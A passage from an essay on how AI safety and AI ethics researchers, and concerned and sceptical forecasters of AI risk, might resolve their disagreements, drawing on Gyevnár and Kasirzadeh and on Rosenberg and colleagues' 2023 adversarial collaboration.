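Interest in public oversight is less evenly shared between AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the subject in 13 of 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the two fields, but in only one of 21 such ethics papers. The few researchers who already connect the fields could help start joint projects, although relying on so few people would leave the connection fragile.

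Joint work can also create pressure to agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against turning differences into a false consensus, and want researchers to separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values. In the bandit model, if the last people testing B gave it up to reach agreement, the community would lose its only source of new evidence. A joint project should therefore let its members publish separate conclusions and continue their own research.

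The 2023 adversarial collaboration is the most direct test of whether contact brings the concerned and sceptical camps closer, and the gap between their estimates barely narrowed. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether a smaller group of people who work particularly well together would do better if they had more time, met in person and had researchers to support them. They also ask whether a project on another equally divisive subject would have the same result.

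### If distrust is not the cause

A neutral body or an anonymous report can help only when people discount evidence because they distrust its source. Luke and Heidi, for example, trusted all the data but misread it, so more data from a trusted panel would have made their disagreement with Wilma worse. They needed to discuss how to interpret the data.

Some of the differences between the AI camps may be ones that no particular piece of evidence would settle. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI. A reader of their summary pointed out that if these participants trusted such arguments only about AI, they might be defending a conclusion they were already attached to.

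Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the study suspected that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These impressions are weak evidence, because each group had only 11 people and the groups were recruited in different ways. But if temperament affects how people judge an unprecedented risk, changing who presents the arguments won't remove the difference.

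Before paying for a neutral panel, an organizer could check for distrust by showing researchers the same result attributed to scientists from different camps. If the names made little difference to how much the researchers believed the result, a more trusted source would be unlikely to help.
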